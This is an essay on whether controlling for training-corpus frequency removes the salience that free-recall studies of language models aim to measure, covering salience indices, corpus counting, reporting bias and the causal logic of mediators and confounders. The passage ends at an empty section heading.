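# Does controlling for corpus frequency remove the salience it is meant to isolate in language models?

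## Free recall, salience and the reason for controlling frequency

In a free recall task, a person or a language model lists members of a category without being given options. Anthropologists and psychologists have used such tasks with people for decades, and researchers now use them with language models. Items that come up readily and early have high salience. Some researchers take high salience as a sign of what a model treats as important. Others first remove the part of the result that is due to how often each item occurs in the model's training text.

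In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to name ten cities in each of twenty new conversations. Paris, London and Tokyo repeatedly appear near the top of the list. Dhaka and Lagos, both larger than Paris, rarely appear.

That order can naturally be read as a priority. Nothing in the question favoured Paris, so the tilt must come from the model, and a user who relies on such lists will hear about Paris far more often than about Dhaka. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) read lists in roughly this way in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*. In March 2025 they put 2,070 consumer questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and computed how often each model's favourite item appeared among its top five recommendations. For electric cars the favourite was Tesla, which appeared in around 90% of answers from all three models. They call this a stable preference,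 though they also name frequency in the training data as a likely cause. Their questions differ somewhat from a bare request for ten cities because they asked for advice.

A sceptic answers that Paris simply occurs more often in the training text. A language model is trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of writing. If "Paris" follows phrases like "cities such as" more often than "Dhaka" does, training alone makes the model more likely to produce "Paris", whatever anyone thinks of either city. Some evidence supports this, but it is uneven. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, asked people and models for words beginning with F. Among people, a word's log frequency correlated at 0.55 with how often they produced it. Across eleven model configurations, the same correlation ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4o to 0.54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The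 frequencies came from SUBTLEX, a collection of film and television subtitles, so some of the low figures may reflect a poor match with the models' training text.

### From lists to a salience score

The method comes from cognitive anthropology, where it is called free listing. Wagner notes in *Free Listing Is a Reliable Method for Elucidating the Conceptual Structure* that psychologists use very similar tasks to study memory. Fieldworkers have asked people to list the animals they know, the plants that treat intestinal worms, and the things that gods dislike. In *Comparative cultural salience*, Thompson and Zhang (2006) used lists of countries to show how to compare groups of respondents.

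It was unclear from the start what such lists measure. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2016), in *AnthroTools*, a guide to software for free-list data, describe salience as an item's "cognitive accessibility and/or importance". Accessibility and importance can differ, and a list does not separate them. Gatewood (1984), in *Familiarity, Vocabulary Size, and Recognition Ability in Four Semantic Domains*, had 54 American students list musical instruments, fabrics, trees and hand tools. Three measures of familiarity (a ranking, a self-rating and, as a rough proxy, the student's sex) accounted for 41 to 50% of the variance in list length. Gatewood also saw circular reasoning in earlier work on vocabulary. Scholars explained a people's many words for snow or cattle by the culture's emphasis on these things, but used the many words as part of the evidence for that emphasis.

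There are several ways to turn lists into a number. The linguist Urmas Sutrop proposed this one in 2001:

S = F / (N × mP)

F is the number of lists that include the item, N is the total number of lists, and mP is the item's mean position in the lists that include it. If Paris is in 15 of the 20 lists at a mean position of 3, its score is 15 / (20 × 3), or 0.25. The score is 1 when the item comes first in every list and 0 when it appears in none.

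A common alternative, Smith's S, gives an item in position k of a list of n items the value (n + 1 − k) / n, and then averages over all the lists, with zero for those that leave the item out. Third place in a list of ten is worth 0.8, so Paris gets 15 × 0.8 / 20, or 0.60. The two indices need not agree on the order of cities, as three invented cases show:

| City | Lists naming it, of 20 | Mean position | Sutrop's S | Smith's S |
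|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 15 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| London | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Rome | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sutrop's index weights the top of the list heavily, so a drop from first place to second halves the score. Smith's S falls by the same amount with each place. A researcher who wants to know whether Rome is more salient than its frequency predicts may therefore get a different answer from each index, even before controlling for frequency.

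N counts individuals in a human study but usually counts repeated runs of one system in a model study, and those runs resemble each other far more than people do. In the F-word task, 106 people produced 476 different words, while the most varied model produced 226 from 106 prompts that included the same people's ages and education levels. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, tried to increase the variety of three models' answers by having each play thirty occupations at eight temperatures (the setting that governs randomness). Overall, human lists of animals still ranged more widely. So 15 of 20 runs naming Paris is much weaker evidence of a shared "culture" than 15 of 20 people naming it. The score also needs an uncertainty estimate, for instance from resampling the lists and recomputing the score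 each time, as *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores* recommends.

Position in the list has a further weakness, because each item depends on those before it. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities and found that the names were grouped by theme. For example, Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell were numbers 66 to 69. The same may happen with real cities. Once a model has started listing European capitals, it is likely to name Rome soon.

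The wording of the request also affects the answer. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 4,442 open-ended prompts of the form "choose a random …" thirty times each, then put each question inside thirty everyday scenarios. When asked for a popular butterfly, one model chose the monarch every time without a scenario and 93% of the time with one. The random number it gave most often, 42, fell from 73% of answers to 13% when scenarios were added. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strongly repeated answers persisted across the scenarios. Twenty runs of a single prompt may therefore reflect the wording of that prompt as much as the model's general tendencies.

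### Counting a city in a training corpus

To test the sceptic's answer, the researcher must estimate exposure, meaning how often each city appeared in the model's training data. The usual estimate is corpus frequency, a count of the city's name in a body of text.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, made such counts for people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They took each item's name and aliases from Wikidata, an open database. Some aliases, such as "us" for the United States, could refer to something else, so they had another model, GPT-4.1, remove them. They searched 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with an index that avoids double counting when names overlap, as "New York" and "New York City" do.

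Mentions of cities are hard to count because a city's main name is often ambiguous. A plain text search for Nice also finds the adjective, a search for Reading finds the verb, and a search for Paris finds the first name and the town in Texas. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, counts a name only if it refers to the entity in context, and excludes names that merely describe something else. It would not count "University of London" as a mention of London, though a plain search would. One argument for the looser count in a study of exposure is that the model trains on the word "London" in both cases.

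Researchers then usually take logarithms, because the counts are so unequal. In the training text of *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), mentions of countries range from 26 to 165,998, and mentions of people from 0 to 9,598. On the raw scale, a few very frequently mentioned entities would determine any fitted line, and the difference between 26 and 260 mentions would be negligible. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase adds one, so the country counts range from about 1.4 to 5.2. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers commonly add one to every count first.

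Researchers can count how often a term occurs in a model's training text only if the developer has published the corpus. Mozafari and colleagues could do this for the OLMo models, whose training text is open, and left out other models because theirs was not available. When the corpus is unpublished, researchers use substitutes. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) takes general word-frequency scores from a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and news, which provides the same measure for every model but does not describe any model's training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses a model's internal representations to estimate how often a term occurred in training. It fits the estimator on one model with known counts and applies it to another without using that model's counts, but this requires access to the model's internals.

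### Three forms of frequency control

A frequency control is any step that removes the part of a result that corpus frequency predicts. What remains is residual salience.

With regression, the researcher fits a line that predicts each city's salience from the logarithm of its count, and keeps the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. If the line predicts 0.20 for a city mentioned as often as Paris, and Paris scores 0.25, its residual is 0.05. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses a closely related method. It includes word frequency in a regression with other predictors of a model's word probabilities, and each coefficient measures what one predictor adds when the others stay fixed.

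Frequency matching compares only cities with similar counts. If Paris and Chicago had nearly the same count and the model still named Paris much earlier, the count could not explain the gap. In free recall the model picks the items, so the researcher has to match them afterwards. *An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming* (2025) uses a looser method, sampling 1,000 words from each of 30 frequency bands.

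Dividing out a prior means dividing a city's probability in the lists by the probability expected from its frequency alone. If Paris opened 30% of the lists and made up 10% of city mentions in the corpus, the ratio would be 3. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) uses SLOR, a version for whole sentences, to check its results. SLOR subtracts the log-probabilities of the individual words from that of the sentence and adjusts for length.

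These methods can disagree on the same data. Simple division assumes that doubling a city's mentions should double its probability. Regression estimates the strength of the relation from the cities, but still depends on choosing the right shape of curve. Matching needs no curve, but it drops every city that has no counterpart with a similar corpus frequency, and the most famous cities are the most likely to be dropped.

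### Prominence, exposure, salience and preference

All these controls act on salience by way of a count, and the argument about them easily slides between four different things.

The cultural prominence of Paris is the attention that a society gives it, through visits, films and news coverage, and it doesn't depend on language models. Exposure is how often Paris appeared in a particular model's training data. The two can differ because a city may matter greatly to people who publish little of what ends up in a training corpus, and because the name "Paris" also appears in time-zone menus and publishers' addresses, which have little to do with interest in the city. A count of the main training text also leaves out later training. In one OLMo model, Vo and colleagues found a single dominant answer on 17.8% of prompts after the initial training and on 51.5% after the last stage.

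Salience is the 0.25, which describes the model's lists and does not imply liking. Hiroshima might come up early in a list of cities because of the atomic bomb, but that would not indicate approval. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) makes the same distinction in its study of software recommendations. It counts a brand as mentioned even when the remark about it is negative, so sentiment needs a separate measure.

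Preference is a disposition to favour one item over another when the choice is about value rather than what comes to mind. To find it, the researcher has to name both options and ask the model to choose, for example whether Paris or Dhaka should get a new hospital. The order in which items are listed does not consistently predict these choices. When Blumer and colleagues had models choose between pairs from their list of fictional cities, the Gemini models tended to favour names from themes that came later in the list. Within a theme, however, Gemini 3 Flash favoured the earlier names, choosing them 56% of the time. The wording of the question also affected the results. When asked which of two cities it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically.

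Controlling for corpus frequency can lead to over-control, which means adjusting for a variable that carries part of the effect being measured. If people write about Paris often because it matters to them, controlling for frequency may also remove some of that importance from the salience score. Without this control, a researcher can mistake exposure for preference and report that a model favours Paris when the name only appeared more often in its training data.

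## What a corpus count records

The over-control objection rests on the premise that writers mention Paris more often because more people pay attention to it. If counts mostly reflected page templates and advertising instead, subtracting them would remove little of the city's importance.

In one small test of this premise, newspaper counts tracked which cities people had heard of somewhat better than they tracked the cities' populations. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of these cities they had heard of. The number of articles correlated at 0.79 with the share of residents who recognised a city and at 0.70 with its population. Recognition and population correlated at 0.60. Essen and Dortmund, for example,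 are large but got little coverage, and recognition of them was also low. Counts of American cities in the German weekly *Die Zeit* gave a similar pattern.

### Exposure and Wikipedia page views

A training corpus is much less tidy than a newspaper. Mozafari and colleagues ran the most direct test on training text, using two OLMo models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata for each of five types, such as places and artworks. They ranked the entities of each type by their counts in the training text, then kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, for 2,000 entities in all. They measured popularity outside the corpus by counting views of each entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text ends.

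They asked the models about popularity in two ways. In the first, a model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000 three times, and they took the average. In the second, the model saw two entities and chose the more popular one, with the majority of three answers deciding each pair. They turned these choices into a single score per entity with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength that accounts for its wins and losses. Finally, they correlated each measure with exposure by rank (Spearman's correlation), and averaged over the five types:

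| Measure correlated with exposure | All entities | Least exposed | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7B model, direct score | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, pairwise choice | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 32B model, direct score | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 32B model, pairwise choice | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The 0.76 correlation is weaker support for the premise than it looks, because much of it comes from combining two extremes in one sample. Suppose page views ranked all 200 well-known places above all 200 obscure ones, but ordered the places within each group at random. The correlation over the 400 places would still be 0.75, because three quarters of the variance in 400 ranks lies between the top half and the bottom half. The overall figure therefore shows mainly that page views and corpus counts agree on which places are well known and which are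 obscure.

The correlations within each group may instead be too low, because each group covers only 4% of the entities drawn and a narrow range tends to shrink correlations. A correlation over all 5,000 entities of a type would be more informative, but the paper does not give one.

The correlation also varies widely by entity type. Among the most exposed entities, page views correlated with exposure at 0.70 for places and at 0.16 for artworks. A model that lists ten cities picks well-known ones, so 0.70 is probably the most relevant figure for Paris and Dhaka. That correlation is fairly strong, but it leaves about half of the variation in page-view ranks unexplained.

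Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia, but their results do not test this because they report no correlation between the judgments and page views. They report only correlations with exposure, such as 0.80 for the 32B model's pairwise choices and 0.76 for page views. Given those figures, the choices could still correlate with page views at 0.85, and would then follow page views more closely than exposure. The reported correlations are also mixed, since over all entities page views are closer to exposure than either measure from the 7B model.

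They also take the correlation of 0.10 among the least exposed entities as a sign that page views become unreliable there. A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is unreliable. The models' judgments stay closer to the counts in this group, but the models learned from the same text the counts are based on. The agreement between judgments and counts supports the count as a measure of exposure and is little evidence about prominence.

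The questions were about popularity, so a model that picks a film star over a vaccine researcher may be right, and its answer does not show that it ranks the film star as more important. The models also did not list anything freely, so the results are only indirect evidence about salience.

The paper interprets the same counts in two ways that are hard to combine. It calls exposure "a meaningful proxy for real-world salience", but it also treats exposure as the source of a "popularity bias" in the models. If mentions are good evidence of popularity, a model can reasonably rely on them to answer questions about popularity. Its answer is biased only where mentions don't match popularity, for instance when a place has many mentions but few people look it up. To find the bias, researchers would have to examine such cases separately, which the paper doesn't do.

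### Mentions with other causes

Web pages repeat a lot of text that nobody wrote out of interest in its subject. *The Pile* (2021), which documents a large training collection of that name, counted 13-word sequences in Common Crawl, an archive of the web. An instruction from forum menus ("select the forum that you want to visit") appeared about 180,000 times, and text from Amazon's affiliate advertising was also among the 1,000 most common sequences. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found that phrases such as "read more" and "view map" were among the most frequent in most languages. In its translated texts, most of the frequent phrases for the languages with the most data came from hotels and legal notices. In some African languages, Biblical words were very frequent.

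A booking site that prints "hotels in Paris" on thousands of pages adds thousands of mentions to the city's count without anyone having thought about Paris each time. But hotels are built where visitors go, so some of this repetition results from the city's prominence.

Whole documents repeat as well. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), about half of the documents in RedPajama, another open collection, are duplicates. In the Pile the share is over 60%, partly because its makers deliberately included some sources several times. Builders of other corpora have removed much of the repetition. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens whose makers dropped frequently repeated paragraphs and pages with duplicate web addresses. Counts from such a corpus should be less affected by duplication than counts from the raw web. Any remaining copies still count as exposure, because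 the model trains on each of them, and they cause an error only when a researcher treats the count as a measure of prominence.

Repetition without prominence can mislead people too. Goldstein and Gigerenzer had 16 residents of Munich return to the laboratory over four weeks and judge which of two American cities was larger. In the last week, some questions paired a city that a participant knew only from the earlier sessions with a new one. Participants chose the city from the earlier sessions 74% of the time, although they had learned only its name.

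Ambiguous names like Nice and Reading also inflate counts. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) tested how well simple name matching identifies the country an image caption refers to. On captions into which they had inserted the names of some 57,000 towns and cities, the countries it assigned were correct 24% of the time. On ordinary web captions, they were correct 90% of the time, but the method found only 28% of the locations. A language model that used each caption's context and a database of places did far better on both sets.

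The choice of method can change which country ranks first. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, matched country names, cities and words such as "Japanese" in the captions of CC12M, a collection of 12 million images, and Iceland ranked first. Basu and colleagues looked at CC12M captions about 20 common things, such as houses and flags, and the United States and the United Kingdom ranked highest. The two studies also used different samples, so matching errors may not fully explain the difference. Repeated captions could produce the same result. Either way, it would be hard to argue that Iceland's lead reflects its place in the culture.

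A count can also be too low when an entity has several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the frequency of an entity, under all its names, from the frequency of one particular name. The entity's frequency is the natural measure of prominence, since an article about "the French capital" is about Paris. The name's frequency may matter as much for free recall, because the model has to produce a particular name.

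### Whose attention the text records

Even a clean count measures the attention of writers in the languages the corpus collects. In Re-LAION, a large set of English image captions, Basu and colleagues found that the number of captions per country correlated at 0.84 with the size of the country's economy but only at 0.26 with its population. South America accounted for 1.8% of the English captions that named a location, but 26.4% of the Spanish ones. Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar link with national income across five caption collections.

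These captions train systems that handle images, but text corpora are skewed in the same way. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports 211.5 million mentions of France and 67.3 million of Brazil in OLMo-2's training text, although Brazil has about three times as many people and fifteen times the area.

This is consistent with the premise, since a rich country may really be more prominent among people who write in English. But a researcher who says that frequency records "what a culture finds important" has to say which culture, because the Spanish captions would give a different ranking.

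Writers also leave out what readers already know. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias. People write about what is worth telling, so how often an event appears in text can be very different from how often it happens. In their counts, "murdered" was far more common than "exhaled". Captions show a similar pattern. Few readers care where a kitchen is, but a flag tells them little if they don't know its country. In Re-LAION, 83% of captions about kitchens gave no location, compared with 20% of captions about flags.

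Reporting bias can make a corpus count either a better or a worse record of prominence. Murder is rarer than breathing but gets far more attention, so a count that favours murder reflects prominence better than it reflects how often each occurs. But counts can miss things so familiar that nobody needs to name them. A newspaper in Lagos can write "the city", or just name a district, where a foreign newspaper has to write "Lagos". If this is common, counts understate how important places are to the people who live in them. Gordon and Van Durme's murder example concerns actions, so applying it to city names is an inference.

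### What a total leaves out

Two cities can have the same count but very different roles in the text. One may be the setting of novels while the other appears mostly in addresses. Zeldes and Lin (2025), in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, studied this difference within single documents. They scored every entity from 0 to 5 by how many of five summaries of the document mentioned it, because a summary has room only for what matters most. For example, a guide to Oakland says that the city nurtured the novelists Amy Tan and Maya Angelou. All five summaries mention Oakland, and none mentions either novelist.

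Entities mentioned more often had higher scores. Those with one mention averaged about 0.13, and those with more than eight averaged close to 3. The number of mentions correlated with the score at 0.45. The evenness of their spread over the document was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.54 in absolute value. (The paper prints both figures as r², but one is negative, so they are presumably ordinary correlations.) Entities also tended to score higher if they first appeared early in the document, or in a clause close to its main point. When Zeldes and Lin put all their predictors into one regression, the number of mentions and their spread both still contributed, along with position, grammar and the type of entity. Genre also made a difference. People were the most salient type overall, but in travel guides they ranked below places, plants and animals.

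This is good evidence that text reflects importance in ways the total count misses, at least within a document. It is less certain that the same holds for a whole corpus. The scores also depend partly on language models, which wrote four of the five summaries for most of the documents.

In a follow-up in *Expect the Unexpected?*, Lin and Zeldes (2026) tested how much an entity's name helps to predict the rest of its document. They put the name in front of each sentence and measured how improbable the sentence was under a small language model. Names that appeared in all five summaries lowered this measure by about a third of a standard deviation, while names that appeared in none hardly changed it. Central entities thus seem to carry information about the rest of the document. But repetition may explain some of the effect, since a central entity's name often recurs in the sentences themselves.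 In one example, the word "discrimination" precedes a sentence about the prevalence of discrimination.

A count also doesn't measure how varied a word's contexts are. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the Re-LAION captions, but its images are less diverse. The Norway captions are mostly about mountains, views and bridges, while the Mexico captions also cover the police, the state and migrants. Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.54 across countries between the number of images and their diversity.

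Memory research suggests that appearing in a wider variety of contexts doesn't make a word come to mind more easily. Criss, Aue and Smith (2011), in *The effects of word frequency and context variability in cued recall*, compare the rare words "soccer", which almost always appears in writing about sport, and "wrist", which also appears in writing about medicine and jewellery. In the earlier studies they review, people who learned a list of words and then recalled as many as they could did better with frequent words and, separately, with words from few contexts. Criss and colleagues then tested cued recall, where people learn pairs of words and later see one word from each pair and try to recall the other. In their first experiment, people recalled 30 to 38% of frequent words and 15 to 22% of rare ones. It made little difference whether the word they had to recall appears in many contexts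 or few.

Recalling a list learned minutes ago differs from naming cities, but these results suggest a problem with frequency controls. Frequency and variety usually rise together in text, yet they can have opposite effects on recall. If a researcher subtracts only frequency, any effect of variety stays in the residual and may be mistaken for importance.

A corpus count also doesn't record what writers think of a place. A mention of Paris adds one to the total whether the writer loves the city or hates it, although positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, as the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968.

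### Word statistics and what people list

If text frequency records what is prominent in people's minds, it should predict which members of a category they name. *Linguistic Distributional Knowledge and Sensorimotor Grounding both Contribute to Semantic Category Production* (Banks, Wingfield and Connell, 2021) tested this with 60 native speakers of English and 117 categories, from animals and tools to crimes and emotions. Twenty people named members of each category aloud, with up to a minute per category.

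Word frequency alone explained only 2.3% of the variance in how many people named a word, 4.0% in how many named it first, and 0.1% in its average position in the lists. Banks and colleagues then added two predictors. One was how much more often than chance the word occurs near the name of its category in film and television subtitles. The other was how similar the thing and its category are, based on ratings of how people see, hear, touch and use them. Together, the three predictors explained between 8 and 9% of the variance in each measure. In a second experiment, ratings of how typical a thing is of its category were often a better predictor than any of the three.

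These figures are far below the correlation of 0.55, or about 30% of the variance, that Qiu and colleagues found when people named words beginning with F. The letter F doesn't restrict meaning, so less competes with frequency. When people name members of a category, meaning also guides which words they think of. "Time" is much more common than "giraffe", but that doesn't help someone trying to think of animals.

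The small percentages probably understate the role of frequency, though. The analysis covered only words that at least two people had named, so it could not show whether rare words fail to come up at all. It also pooled 117 categories of very different sizes, and a word that almost everyone names in a small category might have been one of dozens in a large one. The role of frequency may also differ for city names, since most people learn about distant cities largely through language.

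The result for nearby words also suggests that total mentions may be the wrong count for free recall. Counting "Paris" only near words such as "city" or "capital" would exclude many of its uses as a first name or in a publisher's address. That count would be closer to what a model draws on when asked to name ten cities, but probably also closer to the city's prominence, so subtracting it could remove more of what the researcher wanted to measure.

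## The over-control argument, premise by premise

If corpus counts partly record attention, a researcher who subtracts them may also subtract attention. The argument that this happens has four premises:

1. The more prominent a city is, the more often people write about it.
2. The more often a city occurs in a model's training text, the more readily the model names it.
3. Frequency is therefore a mediator, meaning a step through which prominence affects recall.
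4. Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

If all four premises are true, controlling for frequency understates the total effect of prominence on recall, which is its effect by all routes combined. In simple cases, the control does not distort the direct effect, which is the part that does not pass through frequency.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly correlational. Counts and page views correlate fairly well for places, though templates and ambiguous names also add to the counts. The same correlation would arise if people paid attention to a city because they kept reading its name. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiment in Munich suggests that this also happens, since participants judged cities to be larger after merely seeing their names several times. Attention and frequency probably each increase the other. When an earthquake hits a little-known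 city, reporters write about it because readers want to know what happened, and the articles then make the city better known. The premise requires only that attention leads people to write more, since part of the count is then an effect of prominence.

The second premise has a clear mechanism, since training adjusts a model to predict the words in its text. The measured relation is much less clear, and it almost disappeared for GPT-4o in Qiu and colleagues' word task. A defender of frequency controls could say that if total mentions hardly affect a model's lists, adjusting for them would remove little.

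The over-control argument can survive this reply, even if the total count has no effect of its own. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) go through 17 small causal diagrams and work out for each whether adjusting for a certain variable brings an estimate closer to the true causal effect. In one diagram, the control variable is an effect of the mediator and has no influence on the outcome. Adjusting for it still biases the estimate, because doing so partly holds the mediator fixed. Total mentions of Paris could work like this. Suppose that only mentions near words like "city" or "capital" make a model list Paris. The total includes those mentions and tends to rise with them, so adjusting for it removes some of their influence.

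The third premise can be false even when the first two are true. Prominence might add mentions of a city only in novels and songs, while models learn to list cities only from timetables and drop-down menus. Prominence would then raise the city's total mentions without raising recall through them. The argument requires that the mentions prominence adds also raise recall. In real text, the two kinds of mention probably overlap in part, because a city that people care about also gets more trains and more hotel pages. To find out how much they overlap, researchers would have to count them separately.

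The fourth premise is the best established. Cinelli and colleagues advise against controlling for any mediator when estimating a total effect. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, gives the same advice and extends it to anything that a mediator causes. Miller and Chapman (2001), in *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance*, quote the statistician William Cochran's 1957 warning that such an adjustment may remove most of a real treatment effect. They also discuss a more lenient view from Overall and Woodward (1977), that adjusting for a difference between existing groups can be legitimate if group membership could not have caused the difference. Miller and Chapman are not generally convinced by this view, but a frequency control fails even the lenient test, because prominence can cause a difference in counts.

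The premise is a complaint only for someone who wants the total effect, and some researchers have good reasons to want something else.

### Four roles for frequency

Whether a control helps depends on what causes what. Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, argue that researchers should state and defend a causal structure before choosing their controls. They cite reviews of psychology journals in which more than half of the studies gave no reason for their controls. When researchers did give a reason, it was typically that the control correlated with the predictor. That reason cannot justify controlling for frequency, because frequency would correlate with the predictor in any of four different causal roles.

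Frequency is a confounder when it causes both of the variables a researcher is relating. Suppose that frequent mentions of Paris in the training corpus make a model quicker to list the city and also more likely to choose it as the site for a new hospital. Listing and choosing would then correlate even if neither affected the other, so a researcher testing whether one affects the other should adjust for frequency.

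Frequency can also lie on a confounding path without being its source. A country's wealth may make its cities more prominent and may separately lead its companies to publish more web pages that name them. Adjusting for frequency removes this spurious link between prominence and recall. Wysocki and colleagues call such a variable a "confound-blocker". But if prominence also raises frequency, the adjustment also removes a genuine effect. The researcher would then do better to adjust for wealth instead of frequency.

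Frequency is a mediator when attention to something leads people to write about it and that text leads the model to recall it. But a variable can be a mediator at one time and a confounder at another. Attention to Paris in 1950 led to books about Paris, the books attracted readers in later decades, and those readers wrote web pages. For cases like this, Wysocki and colleagues recommend measuring the control at a time when it acts as a confounder. A researcher with dated documents could measure prominence from 2015 onwards and adjust only for mentions before 2015, so that the effect of prominence through later mentions would still be counted. This adjustment would also remove the effect of Paris's earlier fame, so the result would mostly concern recent changes in prominence.

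In a third role, frequency is a consequence of preference, because people write about cities they like. Liking and prominence both raise the count, which makes frequency a collider, the statistical term for a common effect of two variables. Adjusting for a collider creates a link between its causes, and this can bias the estimate if one of them also affects recall by another route. Liking might do so if people who rate a model's answers during later training favour the cities they like.

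The model's own preference may also affect the count. If a model often recommends Paris and people publish its answers, text collected afterwards will mention Paris more often. That text did not train the model, but a researcher who cannot get the real training corpus may use a recent substitute that includes it. The count would then be partly an effect of the recall it is meant to explain. Cinelli and colleagues' last diagram has this form. Adjusting for an effect of the outcome generally biases the estimate, but if the true effect is zero, the adjusted estimate is zero too, so a researcher can still use it to test for an effect.

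In the fourth role, frequency is part of what the researcher means by "salience" or "prominence". Suppose a researcher measures the prominence of cities by counting newspaper articles, then adjusts for counts in a corpus that contains the same newspapers. This subtracts prominence from itself, and the remainder mostly reflects differences between the two counts. The sociologist Robert Gordon (1987) called this kind of mistake the "partialling fallacy" (partialling is an older word for statistical adjustment). The researcher partials a relationship out of itself by using the same variables "in another guise". Looking back on his 1968 article on regression, Gordon described a study that had found no relation between delinquency and socioeconomic status after holding other variables constant, and he concluded that this result was a statistical artefact. Miller and Chapman repeat a plainer example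 from a textbook by Cohen and Cohen, in which the Himalayas and the Catskills do not differ in average height after adjustment for air pressure.

Frequency is part of salience, rather than a cause of it, only under some definitions. If salience means how readily and how early a city comes up in a list, the definition does not mention text, so frequency can only be a cause. The problem arises when a model's salience is defined as just the frequencies it has learned. For example, training fits a pretrained model's probability of continuing "cities such as" with "Paris" to how often this happens in the text. Even then, the control would have to count that particular phrase to subtract salience from itself, and a count of every "Paris" in the corpus is much broader.

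### The same correlations under two diagrams

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice between a confounder and a mediator. Suppose that across a large set of cities, prominence and recall correlate at 0.60, prominence and frequency at 0.75, and frequency and recall at 0.70. Each measure is standardised, so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The correlation between prominence and recall after adjusting both for frequency is:

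(0.60 − 0.75 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.075 / 0.472 = 0.16

The adjusted slope is the difference in recall that goes with one standard deviation more of prominence when frequency stays the same:

(0.60 − 0.75 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.075 / 0.4375 = 0.17

Without the control, the slope equals the correlation, 0.60. The control has therefore removed 0.43. The same kind of calculation gives frequency an adjusted slope of 0.57, and 0.75 × 0.57 is 0.43, so the missing amount is exactly the part that runs through frequency. The meaning of that part depends on the direction of one arrow:

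| | Frequency is a mediator | Frequency is a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the arrow | Prominence raises frequency | Frequency raises prominence |
| The missing 0.43 | Real effect of prominence | Spurious correlation |
| Total effect of prominence on recall | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Analysis that estimates it | Without the control | With the control |

Both diagrams reproduce all three correlations exactly. Adding more cities would make the correlations more precise, but a researcher still could not tell from them which diagram is right. Wysocki and colleagues argue more generally that one set of correlations can come from a confounder, a mediator, a collider or a mere proxy for the predictor.

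Wysocki and colleagues also warn against treating an adjusted figure as the cautious one. If frequency is a mediator, the total effect is three and a half times the adjusted figure of 0.17, so a researcher who reports 0.17, believing that more controls can only make a claim safer, would understate it. Wysocki and colleagues advise researchers to report results with and without the control and to explain the causal assumptions behind each.

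Evidence other than correlations can help show what causes what. A model cannot change the text it has already been trained on, so its recall cannot affect how often something appears in its own corpus. Developers could also train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often they mention a certain city, to measure the effect of frequency on recall. This would not show how much of a city's count in an ordinary corpus comes from attention, which is the causal link in dispute.

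The usual way of computing residual salience can make the loss larger. The researcher regresses salience on frequency, keeps the residual, and checks whether it rises with prominence. With the invented correlations, the residual rises by only 0.075 for each standard deviation of prominence, less than half the adjusted slope of 0.17. This is because the first step attributes to frequency everything that frequency and prominence predict together, and the second step uses prominence without adjusting it for frequency. To recover the adjusted slope, the researcher has to put both predictors into one regression or adjust prominence for frequency as well.

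Adjusted prominence is an odd quantity, though. In the example, frequency predicts 56% of the variance in prominence, so the slope of 0.17 is estimated from the other 44%. A city scores high on this remainder if it is more prominent than its frequency predicts, and Paris might not. Miller and Chapman describe the same difficulty with children's age, height and weight. One can adjust age for height, but growing is part of getting older for children, so the result is no longer age in any ordinary sense.

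### Text as the only route to prominence

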